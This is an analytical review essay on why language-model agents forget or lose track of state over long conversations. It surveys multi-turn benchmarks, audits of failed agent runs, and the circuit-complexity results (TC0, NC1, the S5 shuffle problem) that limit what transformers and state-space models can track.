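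Both repairs that Laban and colleagues tested add text to the conversation and leave the model's bad answers in place. Their results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that developers cannot simply leave memory to the software around the model. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), deleting the model's earlier replies partly restored scores on the arithmetic task. The same deletion raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 56.1% to 69.2% on the database task in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026).

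One of Laban and colleagues' findings does look like lost information. In the summarizing task, the user adds documents at each turn and the model cites them. By the eighth turn, models gave 20% of their citations to the newest documents, 13% to those from the first turn and only 8% to those from the second. Stronger models generally showed a milder version of this pattern. Performance did not drop in the translation task, where a model can translate each new pair of sentences without revising earlier ones, so early mistakes do not spread.

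If premature answering is a habit, training should be able to remove it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tried this in *Found in Conversation* on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model on example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details. They then trained the model to bring its final answer closer, token by token, to that of a copy of itself. The copy saw each arithmetic problem as a single list, while the model saw it spread over several turns with its own earlier replies in between.

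The trained models reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message scores on arithmetic conversations, closing 75 to 100% of the gap. With at most six GPU-hours of further training, most of the gain carried over to database queries and tool calls. Chen and colleagues call the gap "behavioral rather than capability-bound". The base model kept the same architecture and number of parameters, and a small add-on held the new training. However, the models were small, and the researchers trained and tested them with the same style of artificial conversation. The result also doesn't show whether a model can copy a very long string. It is still strong evidence that post-training can remedy the drop that Laban and colleagues measured.

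### The same test on newer models

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the 33% as a comparison with the list of shards in one message, while the original 39% is a comparison with the unsplit problem. Measured against the list, the original loss would be about 36%.

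In November, Queen and Zou (2026) published a broader check, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, which repeated 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 and fitted a trend to each. They class the difficulty with multi-turn instructions as weakened, meaning that a good part of the effect remains. They class the older finding that models miss facts in the middle of long texts as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the effect remains. The difficulty with multi-turn instructions is therefore going away more slowly.

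Other tests also show that the drop continues and that it varies a lot between models. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of changes to 542 programs. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the programs lost behavior that had worked earlier. Five of the six models had their worst losses in the second or third round. Llama-3.1-8B declined much more than the larger commercial models and finished far below the 32B open models.

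*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) covers systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Most of them did worse when the question arrived as a series of clues than when it arrived in a single message, but at least one model did nearly as well both ways. If that model is a transformer, then transformers can do well on this test.

### Notes that a model keeps for itself

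An agent that works with someone for months cannot fit every conversation into its context window, so it has to keep notes. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on this note-keeping with 3,065 generated histories, each about 17 sessions between a user and an assistant. After each session, the model writes notes on what is worth keeping, then adds to or deletes from its existing notes to reflect any changes. When asked a question at the end, it picks up to 16 notes and answers from them.

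The researchers also had each model answer the same 61,210 questions from the correct notes, which human reviewers had checked. With these notes, accuracy ranged from 79% to 96%. With their own notes, the 16 open-weight models averaged 48% and the 4 proprietary ones averaged 57%. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored highest at 75%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70%.

To find out where the information goes missing, Tao and colleagues tested the stages separately.

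- **Writing notes.** Open-weight models recorded only about 15% of what the reviewed notes contain. A typical model ended with about 75 notes, compared with 324 in the reviewed set.
- **Updating notes.** This stage is the closest to state tracking. Even with correct earlier notes to work from, the open-weight models averaged 18.6 and the proprietary ones 24.5 on a 100-point measure of correct additions and deletions. About four in five of the deletions they made were wrong, and a wrongly deleted note is gone for good.
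- **Finding notes.** The leading models ranked a relevant note first for 85 to 89% of questions. When a question needed several notes, though, no model averaged more than 63% of them.

The score for writing notes partly measures whether a model agrees with the reviewers about what matters. Kimi K3 recorded less than a fifth of the reviewed notes and still answered three-quarters of the questions, so many of the missing notes evidently mattered little. Guessing also raises the final score. Qwen3-4B did worse than Qwen3.5-9B at every separate stage but finished ahead, 44% to 38%, because it declined to answer 16% of the questions and the larger model declined 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best notes by the combined measure of accuracy and completeness, but declined so often that it finished at 42%.

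The models are good at using information selected for them but poor at selecting it themselves. Some of this is the effect of a fixed harness, in which a model sees only the current session while writing notes and can never search the old transcripts. A different harness might recover much of the lost performance without any change to the network. The weak results for updating are harder to explain this way, because that test gave the model both the current conversation and the correct earlier notes.

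### State tracking in long logs

In the conversation test, a model's own mistakes hinder it. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes that problem by having models answer questions about logs of a game that a program has already played. In the game, the player tries to identify a hidden Pokémon by guessing. After each wrong guess, the game lists which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. Search tools supply lists of candidates. The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens.

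Scores differed widely between models. Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 out of 100 even at 2 million tokens. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on short logs, but at a million tokens GPT-4.1 fell below 30 and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40. Open-weight models scored close to zero at that length. The memory add-ons that Fang and colleagues tested did not generally score higher than the same model without them.

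The hardest question is which item fits all the clues so far. GPT-4.1 got about 30 to 40% of these right on shorter logs. When the researchers replaced every name with a code, such as Item_84 for a Pokémon, nearly every model's accuracy dropped to about zero. They conclude that models had been relying on what they already knew about Pokémon and are poor at tracking the state of the game without that knowledge. That is plausible, but codes that differ by a character or two are also easier to confuse than names, so the test does not separate weak state tracking from the weak copying that ContractBench is meant to measure.

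Fang and colleagues also estimated how much text a model has to go through to collect the evidence for one question. They compared GPT-4.1's accuracy on four kinds of question while keeping the whole log at 128,000 tokens.

| Log format | Question about | Text needed (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few long turns | The game's replies | 536 | 68.2% |
| Many short turns | The game's replies | 2,044 | 47.3% |
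| Many short turns | Search results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few long turns | Search results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the evidence spreads out. If that pattern holds for other models, a harness that trims search results would help immediately. The pattern also means that the near-zero scores on the hardest question, like those on ContractBench's recall task, could be the result of a gradual decline. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the warehouse logs in Guo and colleagues' test suggests that accuracy still declines in newer models, but only once the evidence is more spread out.

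*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) may show failures that all models share. It tests 110 conversational skills at depths from 0 to 6, where a greater depth means a longer conversation. Saban ran five models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini) five times on each of 363 tasks, then grouped the tasks by which models failed them. Every model failed the 162 tasks in the largest group, which are mostly at depth 6.

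The tasks were grouped by which models failed them, so the group that every model failed is uniform by definition, and its uniformity is less decisive than it sounds. The useful information is that the group is large and consists mostly of the longest conversations. The tasks also came from a search for the depth at which models start to fail, so difficult conversations are likely to be overrepresented. Only 33 of the 363 tasks test state tracking, and Saban does not report a separate score for them. The group that every model failed also includes problems with ambiguity and formatting.

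The models differed on some smaller groups of tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 passed ten tasks about revised instructions and references to much earlier messages, while the GPT and Claude models failed roughly nine in ten. Saban treats this only as a lead to follow up because the group has just ten tasks. GPT-5.4 failed almost all of another group of 21 tasks, mostly at depth 0, that every other model passed. Saban suspects a fault in the test software.

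### From a shared drop to a shared cause

Laban and colleagues' study cannot separate the effects of architecture from those of training. All 15 models fail in the same way, and none is known to be anything other than a transformer, so the transformer could be the cause. But the models were also trained in similar ways. Their developers used much of the same public text, most of it finished documents rather than requests that change partway through. Post-training usually rewards a good reply to the latest message, which Chen and colleagues suggest teaches models to answer too soon.

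All 15 models also talked to the same artificial user. Laban and colleagues read 200 conversations by hand and judged that the simulation had worked properly in about 98% of them. Errors were therefore rare, but the artificial user may still not behave like a real person. They think losses with real users are probably larger, and Laban expects people who change their minds to cause steeper drops. Losses could also be smaller, because the artificial user seldom objected to a bad assumption, whereas a person who noticed one might correct it at once. None of these benchmarks measures the drop with real users.

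Comparing sizes within one family of models makes the effect of scale easier to see, because family members share more of their data and training. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests how well assistants use evidence from a user's past text and images as the conversation grows or the harness compacts it. GPT-5's performance was nearly stable, though the commercial models ran under fewer conditions than the open ones. The losses below are percentages for Lost in Conversation and MIRAGE. For DyadMem, they are the difference in points between a model's accuracy with the correct notes and with its own.

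| Test | Models, from smaller to larger | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | Llama 8B, 70B | 37.5%, 35.8% |
| Lost in Conversation | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | 43.8%, 42.1% |
| Lost in Conversation | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro | 34.2%, 35.5% |
| MIRAGE | Qwen3-VL 4B, 8B, 30B | 98.1%, 74.2%, 43.1% |
| DyadMem | Llama 8B, 70B | 54.9, 47.1 points |
| DyadMem | Qwen3.5 4B, 9B, 27B, 397B-A17B | 63.3, 53.2, 45.2, 37.2 points |

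Model size makes almost no difference in Lost in Conversation, but in the other two tests, larger models in a family usually lose much less performance than smaller ones. The exceptions include two Qwen mixture-of-experts models in DyadMem, which use only 3 billion active parameters and do worse than smaller dense models. In MIRAGE, InternVL3.5-20B did worse than the 4B Qwen model, so size is a poor guide across families, as it was in ContractBench.

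Lost in Conversation reports a performance drop that is just as severe in models up to ten times larger. Chen and colleagues mostly removed this drop by training small models differently. A failure that persists with scale therefore need not come from the network design, although people cite such results as evidence of an architectural limit. To support that claim, the failure would also have to survive changes in post-training.

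Updating notes in DyadMem is a better candidate for such a failure. Tao and colleagues write of this stage that "Scale does not resolve the problem", and the Qwen3.5 results partly support this. From the smallest model in the table to the largest, the scores were 9.6, 16.4, 23.8 and 22.3, so size helped only up to 27 billion parameters. But Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of that size, scored 30.2, close to the best score of any model, 31.7. Something other than parameter count improved between the two releases, and the scores alone cannot show whether it was the training or the network.

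## Labelled records of agent runs

ContractBench and DyadMem consist of tasks that strain a model's memory, so they cannot show how often poor memory makes agents fail in ordinary work. To measure that, researchers save every message, tool call and result from agents at work. A person or another model labels what went wrong in each failed run, and the researchers count the labels. The counts put an upper limit on how many failures any remedy for memory could prevent. If one failure in twenty comes from poor recall or state tracking, fixing both completely would leave the other nineteen, whether the fix was a new architecture, a larger model or a better harness.

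### How many failures involve memory

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, audited 6,028 failed runs on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. The agents used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its developer's own harness and in Terminus-2, a harness that works with any model. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 describe the cause of each failure in a sample of runs in one sentence, then developed 18 labels from these descriptions. People labelled 200 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled the full set, choosing up to three labels per run. (The paper's appendix gives smaller totals, 182 and 5,898.) The ranges below cover the six combinations of model and harness.

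| Label | What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong factual answer | The agent gave a short answer that was wrong | 23–27% |
| Algorithmic bug | The code ran but contained a specific mistake | 15–23% |
| Hidden-test regression | The code passed the supplied tests and failed the full set | 5–10% |
| Environment block | A missing tool, file or connection stopped the agent | 3–9% |
| Silent deliverable | The agent finished without producing what the task asked for | 1–7% |
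| Syntax error | The code was not valid | about 1% |
| Six less reliable labels together | Timeouts, unchecked claims and others | 17–24% |

Wrong answers and faulty code are the most common failures, and their shares change little when the same model runs in a different harness. None of the 18 labels covers forgetting or losing track of state. The labels came from free-form descriptions, so forgetting was probably not a common explanation in the sample. But most of the labels describe the visible result of a mistake. If an agent answered with a value that a later message had replaced, the judge would label the run "wrong factual answer". At least 14% of the runs in every combination received no label. Some of the benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, are made up of exam questions that an agent can often answer without remembering a long history.

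In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues try to identify the missing skills behind agents' failures. They analyzed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks and sorted the failures into three groups, which concern the agent's plans and actions, its monitoring of the task, and its judgment of the outcome. They then link each type of failure to skills such as state tracking, self-correction and adherence to policy. If the traveller's agent buys a second ticket home because it never noticed that the first purchase had gone through, that would plausibly count as a monitoring failure and suggest a problem with state tracking. But an agent that knew about the first ticket could make the same purchase because it misread the rule against duplicates, so the link from failure to skill is partly a guess about what the model had represented.

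Some failure patterns recur across TRACE's model families, which include Qwen3 models of 1.7B, 4B and 8B. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues recommend training agents with feedback on each step. That may well help, but the fact that many families share a pattern doesn't identify its cause, just as it didn't in Laban and colleagues' study.

Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST*, labelled the failures in 310 runs in which an agent investigated faults in computer systems. The agent lost part of the conversation history in 24% of runs with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in 7% with Kimi-K2 and in none with Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash also scored 75.5% on the tasks, against 28.6% for Kimi-K2 and 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. The models differ in size, developer and training, so the comparison doesn't show whether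 any one of these explains the results. Failed runs with GPT-OSS-120B had 5.3 different kinds of failure on average, so forgetting was seldom the only one.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) assigns each failed run on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, to a single main cause. For a 32B model, 44% of failures were execution problems, such as repeating a step, and 27% were problems with checking the work. The remaining 29% is split among three labels, one of which is context loss, so forgetting was probably the main cause of much less than 29% of that model's failures. The leading commercial models failed mostly at checking.

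Two studies of fewer runs found higher shares. *ElderBench* (2026) covers 63 failed runs by AutoGLM, an agent that operates a phone, and attributes 21 of them, a third, to planning or state tracking. This category includes following the original plan after the screen has changed, which is a state-tracking failure, but also leaving out a necessary step, which may not be. In *Meta-Task* (2026), 47.3% of 146 failed runs on command-line tasks went wrong after a summary of the earlier context dropped an important requirement. The researchers excluded runs that ran out of time, which raises the share of every other cause. The requirements were lost during compaction, so the obvious repair is a harness that keeps them outside the summary. A better model might write a better summary, but even perfect recall of the context window could not recover a requirement that the summary had dropped.

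Together, these counts suggest that forgetting explains perhaps fewer than one in ten failures when a strong model works on a task that fits in its context window. For a weaker model, or in a harness that discards part of the history, the share may be between a quarter and a half. The share caused by poor state tracking is harder to estimate because labellers seldom separate it from planning.

Longer tasks probably raise both shares. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects more than sixty named kinds of failure from 27 papers and sorts them into six groups, one of which is the decline in performance as context accumulates. One study it cites found that web agents succeeded in 40 to 50% of attempts at short tasks and in fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed in a longer history. The necessary information was still in the context window, but the agents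 had mostly lost sight of the goal and become stuck in loops. Albayaydh and colleagues describe their work as a narrative synthesis, not a systematic review. Their six groups reflect what researchers have chosen to study and are weak evidence of how often each failure occurs.

### Size, training and the same mistakes

If larger models failed for different reasons from small ones, the labels might show which failures scale removes. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, looked for such differences by reading 900 runs by hand. The runs come from KAMI, Kamiwaza AI's benchmark of office work, and cover ten tasks with 30 attempts by each of three models. On the full benchmark of 19 tasks, Granite 4 Small (32B parameters) scored 58.5%, Llama 4 Maverick (400B, 17B active) scored 74.6% and DeepSeek V3.1 (671B, 37B active) scored 92.2%. The table gives successes out of 30 on six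 of the ten tasks.

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create two files in a new folder | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Count and average one data file | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Six questions about four data files | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| One database question | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Six database questions | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| One database question, with irrelevant tables | 19 | 19 | 20 |

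Maverick has more than twelve times as many parameters as Granite but did hardly any better on the four data files. It fell into endless repetition in 14 of its 28 failures, sometimes after finding the right approach. Granite usually read the data and estimated the answers when it should have run a program. Size helped least when the models had to ignore irrelevant tables in the database, where all three did about equally well. All ten of DeepSeek's failures there came from multiplying each order by a price from a table it didn't need, and the other two models made the same mistake.

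Few of these failures look like poor recall. In one run, a tool returned the name of the wrong folder and Maverick worked there, although its instructions gave the right one. In 3 of 30 runs of a task that required two exact lines from a text file, DeepSeek dropped the full stop at the end of each line, which ContractBench would count as an integrity failure. But DeepSeek copied seven lines correctly in all 30 runs of a harder version, so the missing full stops look like a habit of tidying text rather than a limit on how much it can copy.

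The most useful comparison in KAMI is with a fourth model, the original DeepSeek V3, which scored 59.4%. V3.1 scored almost 33 points higher with the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the gain. Roig credits reinforcement learning after pre-training, which fits V3.1's strengths in noticing implausible results, checking its assumptions and correcting its own code. But Roig did not vary the training, and acknowledges that outsiders cannot trace a behavior to a particular method because developers keep training details secret. DeepSeek also gave V3.1's base model further pre-training on 840 billion tokens to extend the length of text it could handle, so additional data may account for part of the gain. The comparison shows that a model can improve greatly at office tasks without a change in architecture, but it does not isolate recall or show whether a different architecture would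 have improved more.

The KAMI researchers directly changed only the wording of the task. When they told DeepSeek V3.1 to inspect the database's structure first and to treat a missing company as zero, its successes on the six database questions rose from 127 to 210 out of 240. A similar instruction raised Granite's successes on the single question from 13 to 30 out of 30. A harness could add such an instruction automatically, and neither model needed more parameters to benefit from it.

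*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared small and frontier models on command-line tasks. The small models were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and the frontier model was GLM-5.2, an open model with 744B parameters, 40B of them active. GPT-5 labelled the failed runs from a list that included context loss, defined as forgetting or contradicting recent information. Repeating a step, disobeying the instructions and checking the work poorly were among the most frequent failures for every model, and the small models made each of them more often. Context loss was not one of these three shared failures.

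Repeating a step could mean that an agent has lost track of what it has done, but it is weak evidence on its own. Sebin and colleagues found repeated steps in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs, and an agent diagnosing a fault may have good reason to check the same measurement again.

Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training. It succeeded in 55.1% of attempts on the easier of two sets of tasks and 31.5% on the harder set, compared with 42.0% and 21.6% for the original. The architecture and the number of parameters stayed the same, so training produced these gains. GLM-5.2 did better, at 72.8% and 62.3%, but it differs from the small models in training as well as size.

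Repeated attempts narrowed the gap. When one success in 32 attempts was enough, Tmax-9B solved 84.0% of the easier tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 92.0%. The small model can therefore solve many of the tasks that it fails on a given attempt, as could the models in Laban and colleagues' conversations. On the harder set, the small model needed 32 attempts to match GLM-5.2's result from one. Small models were also worse at recognizing which of their attempts had worked. When choosing among 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each easier task, Qwen picked a successful one 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2 64.6%, while a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%.

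The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of harness in the Harbor experiments. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, Shi and colleagues found that the best and worst of eight models differed by 45 points, while the best and worst of four harnesses differed by 9. This is evidence against changing the harness as a general remedy. But all four harnesses were general-purpose, and one designed to keep an up-to-date list of bookings might matter much more on a task that depends on such a list.

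### How far to trust the labels

Researchers usually report agreement between labellers as Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose two people each apply a label to 10 runs in 100. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly runs that neither labelled. In this example, a kappa of 0.66, which Shi and colleagues report for their human labellers, would mean that the two people had only about seven labelled runs in common.

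Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the human labels was lower, at 0.51, or five or six runs in ten on the same assumptions. Even this figure may be too high, because the researchers revised Gemini's instructions over 14 rounds to match the human labels, then measured its agreement on those same runs. Their counts are reliable enough to show that wrong answers are common and syntax errors are rare, but a difference of a few points between two models could come from Gemini's labelling.

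Higher agreement scores can also mislead. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), whose labels include memory limitation, reports a kappa of 0.61 between two experts on 40 runs and 0.84 between a model judge and one person. The judge may have closely matched that person's reading, but a second person could still have disagreed with both. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people settled the labels for each of 1,184 failed coding runs, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94. This is a much stronger method than leaving the labelling to a model, but both people started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made their labels more alike.

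Some researchers use a model with no human check on the individual labels. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude labelled 96 runs and reported high confidence for only 38 of them. Roig tried several Claude models and open models before reading the KAMI runs by hand. The models gave plausible explanations and cited particular runs, but the explanations did not always hold up on closer inspection. Roig's own labels have a different weakness, because the paper gives no measure of agreement between readers.

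Even perfect labels would leave the cause of a failure uncertain, because labelling a finished run doesn't test what would have prevented the failure. Suppose an agent forgets a requirement that it read forty steps earlier. Post-training that taught it to reread its instructions might have prevented this, as might a larger model or a harness that repeated the requirement at every step. The record would look the same whichever of these would have worked.

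## Mathematical results on which networks can track state

Unlike benchmarks and labelled runs, a mathematical proof can show that no choice of parameters would let a network design, such as one with a fixed number of layers, solve a particular problem. More training data and better post-training cannot overcome that limit, because training only chooses the parameters. These proofs are the strongest support for the view that some failures need a new architecture, so their exact scope matters.

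### Following a sequence of shuffles

The standard test of state tracking is to follow objects as they change places. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes five balls and a list of instructions that begins "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5". To pass, a network must work out where the balls end up for every list, however long. Five objects can be put in 120 orders, and the 120 ways of rearranging them form a group called S5. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in turn gives another operation in the set, and every operation has one in the set that undoes it.

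The same problem arises in less artificial tasks, such as following a story in which five people trade coins or a program that swaps the values of its variables. It also arises in chess if the record of the game gives only the square each piece leaves and the square it reaches. Merrill and colleagues found a sequence of twelve moves that makes two pieces trade places, so a long game can encode any list of swaps.

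*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of state tracking with a short program that sets x, y and z to 0, 1 and 2 and then makes three swaps.

| Step | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Swap x and y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Swap y and z | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Swap x and y | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At the end, x is 2. If the program instead swaps x and y twice in a row and then swaps y and z, the first two swaps cancel out and x ends as 0. Only the order of the swaps has changed.

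A light switch is much easier to track. To know whether it is on, you only need to know whether the number of flips is odd or even, a property called parity. Ten people could each count the flips in a tenth of the list and then add up their counts. This method doesn't work for the list of swaps, because a tally doesn't record their order.

This matters for transformers because each layer processes all tokens at the same time, using only what the previous layer produced. One pass through an 80-layer network therefore contains about 80 sequential steps, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. One layer can easily compute a tally, since attention can average over all the earlier tokens at once, but tracking a list of swaps seems to need one step per swap.

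### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

A network can get around this with three objects. If the objects are placed on a circle, every rearrangement is a turn by zero, one or two places, with or without a reversal of direction. The network can first tally the reversals, which determines whether each turn counts forwards or backwards, and then add up the turns in a second tally. These two tallies are enough for a list of any length.

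Four objects also come apart into a fixed number of tallies, and mathematicians call groups with this property solvable. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can track any system whose changes break down like this, although its layers may have to get wider as the list gets longer. (The width of a network is how many numbers it handles in parallel at each token.)

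S5, the group of all rearrangements of five objects, cannot be built up from commutative groups, which is why the test uses five objects. The difficulty of tracking state in S5 is connected to the open question of whether two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, are the same. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Each gate may check whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches a set threshold, and the circuit may grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of simple two-input gates can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. Nearly all researchers believe that NC1 contains more, but nobody has proved it.

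David Barrington showed in the 1980s that S5, the problem of tracking shuffles of five objects, is among the hardest in NC1, so a TC0 circuit for it would make the two classes the same. Later work, which Merrill and colleagues build on, showed that TC0 circuits can compute anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers can. So if such a transformer could track these shuffles at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

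Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to transformers with a fixed number of layers, a width that grows no faster than a power of the list's length, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of that length. Unless TC0 equals NC1, such a transformer must fail once the list is long enough, but the theorem does not give the length at which it fails.

### The doubling method

A transformer with more layers can do better by combining the swaps before applying them. Take four swaps of the variables above: x and y, y and z, x and y, y and z. The first layer merges the first two swaps into one rearrangement, in which x takes y's value, y takes z's and z takes x's. At the same time, it merges the last two into an identical rearrangement. The second layer merges these two rearrangements into one, in which x takes z's original value, y takes x's and z takes y's. Applied to 0, 1, 2, this gives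 2, 0, 1, the same result as making the four swaps one at a time.

The method works because the swaps can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept. Each position holds the combined effect of two swaps after one layer, four after two layers, and eight after three. The number of layers needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of swaps, rounded up, so 10 layers are enough for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for any finite automaton, a system with a limited number of states and a rule for how each input changes the state.

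*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) states that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the length, though the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 rules out only a fixed number of layers. A very wide network could merge three shuffles per layer and process 1,000 in seven layers, but a table of all the ways to combine three shuffles of five objects has about 1.7 million entries, compared with 14,400 for two. Extra width saves so few layers that the logarithm is still a good working rule.

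One layer per doubling is an idealized figure. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out that Liu and colleagues' construction omits some standard parts of a transformer and labels token positions in an unusual way. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds that with ordinary attention, some of the construction's parameters would have to grow slightly faster than the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's more realistic design needs four layers per doubling plus five more, or 45 layers for 1,000 shuffles and 85 for a million. The small transformers they trained on a version of the S5 task needed 4.8 layers per doubling, close to the theoretical figure.

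They also prove that a transformer can repeat one block of eight layers, once for each doubling of the list's length, and finish with nine other layers. The same parameters work for a list of any length, with longer lists only requiring the network to run for longer. Repeating a block in this way is a mild change of architecture.

### The lengths that agents meet

These results are about depth and do not show that scale is useless. Making a model larger partly by adding layers also lengthens the lists it could follow, and each doubling of the list length takes only a few more layers. But Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a network with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows as fast as any power of the input length.

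The finite context window also makes the theorem much less important in practice. A window of a million tokens cannot hold more than a million shuffles, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 85 layers would be enough for any list that such a model can read at once. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 80. The formula guarantees a solution for 262,144 shuffles with 80 layers, but for only 64 with 32 layers. (The paper's introduction gives 440,000 and 107, apparently because it does not round the number of doublings up.) Better designs might handle longer lists with the same number of layers.

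The failures described so far mostly happened well within these limits. Llama 3 70B was right about as often as chance when three people in a line swapped places ten times. By the formula, ten swaps take four doublings, or 21 layers, and the model has 80. GPT-5.6 Sol got most questions wrong on logs with 2,048 operations, which would take at most 11 doublings. By the same formula, 49 layers would be enough if the state were simple, but OpenAI does not disclose how many the model has.

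Much of what an agent tracks is also easier than S5. When a notice moves a conference to a new date, the agent needs only the latest date. Attention can find the latest value in a fixed number of layers, no matter how many earlier values there were. So no known limit on transformers explains why Qwen2.5-7B gave old values in Guo and colleagues' test. The format of the record matters as well. Merrill and colleagues' proof about chess depends on a notation that leaves out which piece moved, and they say that standard notation may make the task easier. Similarly, if a booking system reports "the valid ticket is now the 14:10", the agent can look up the current ticket instead of working it out from earlier changes.

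One reason not to dismiss the limit altogether is that a model cannot use all its layers for tracking, because it needs some to interpret the text and others to choose the next word. Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Biran and colleagues in which a model had to answer a question in two steps and sometimes finished the first too late for its remaining layers to do the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

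The doubling method also needs very wide layers when the state has many parts. In Liu and colleagues' construction, part of each layer has a width proportional to the square of the number of states. A booking system with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states, the square of which is about a trillion. If the facts change independently, the network can track each one separately with little width. If a change to one depends on several others, the network may not be able to avoid the large width so easily.

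Some problems are harder than S5, such as evaluating a spreadsheet of yes-or-no cells in which each cell is calculated from two earlier ones. Unless the complexity classes NC and P are equal, a transformer cannot solve this problem for every input length, even if its depth grows with the logarithm of that length. An agent faces a similar problem when it tries to predict the result of a long program without running it.

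A depth limit could therefore explain some failures on long, tangled logs when the model has to answer immediately, but it is a poor explanation for an agent losing track of a few bookings.

### Why recurrence is not an automatic cure

An ordinary recurrent network updates its memory after every token, so its number of steps grows with the length of the text. A single layer can track any finite automaton, including one for shuffles of five objects. But each update depends on the previous one, which makes training on long texts slow.

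Linear recurrent networks restrict their memory update to the form h′ = A·h + B, where h is the old memory, h′ is the new one, and the numbers in A and B may depend on the current token. Two such updates combine into a single update of the same form, so the network can use the doubling method to process text during training. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba belong to this family, and their developers hoped that a running memory would make them better than transformers at tracking state.

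Merrill and colleagues showed that S4 and Mamba have the same limit as transformers. S4 updates its memory with a matrix A that is the same for every token. Mamba's A depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the memory by its own factor and never mixes them, and the order of these factors doesn't change their product. TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of update, so unless TC0 equals NC1, these networks cannot track shuffles of five objects at every length with a fixed number of layers.

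Linear recurrent networks can fail even on the light switch. Suppose the memory is one number that starts at 0, and each flip halves it and adds 1. The memory goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. A 16-bit number reaches exactly 2 at the twelfth flip and stays there, so the network can no longer track parity, meaning whether the number of flips is odd or even. If each flip instead multiplies the memory by −1 and adds 1, the memory alternates between 1 and 0. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches the memory along a particular direction. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that if every eigenvalue of every A is zero or positive, a linear recurrent network with finite precision cannot track parity at every length, however many layers it has. Most such networks in use at the time had this restriction,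 and the paper removes it by letting the eigenvalues run from −1 to 1.

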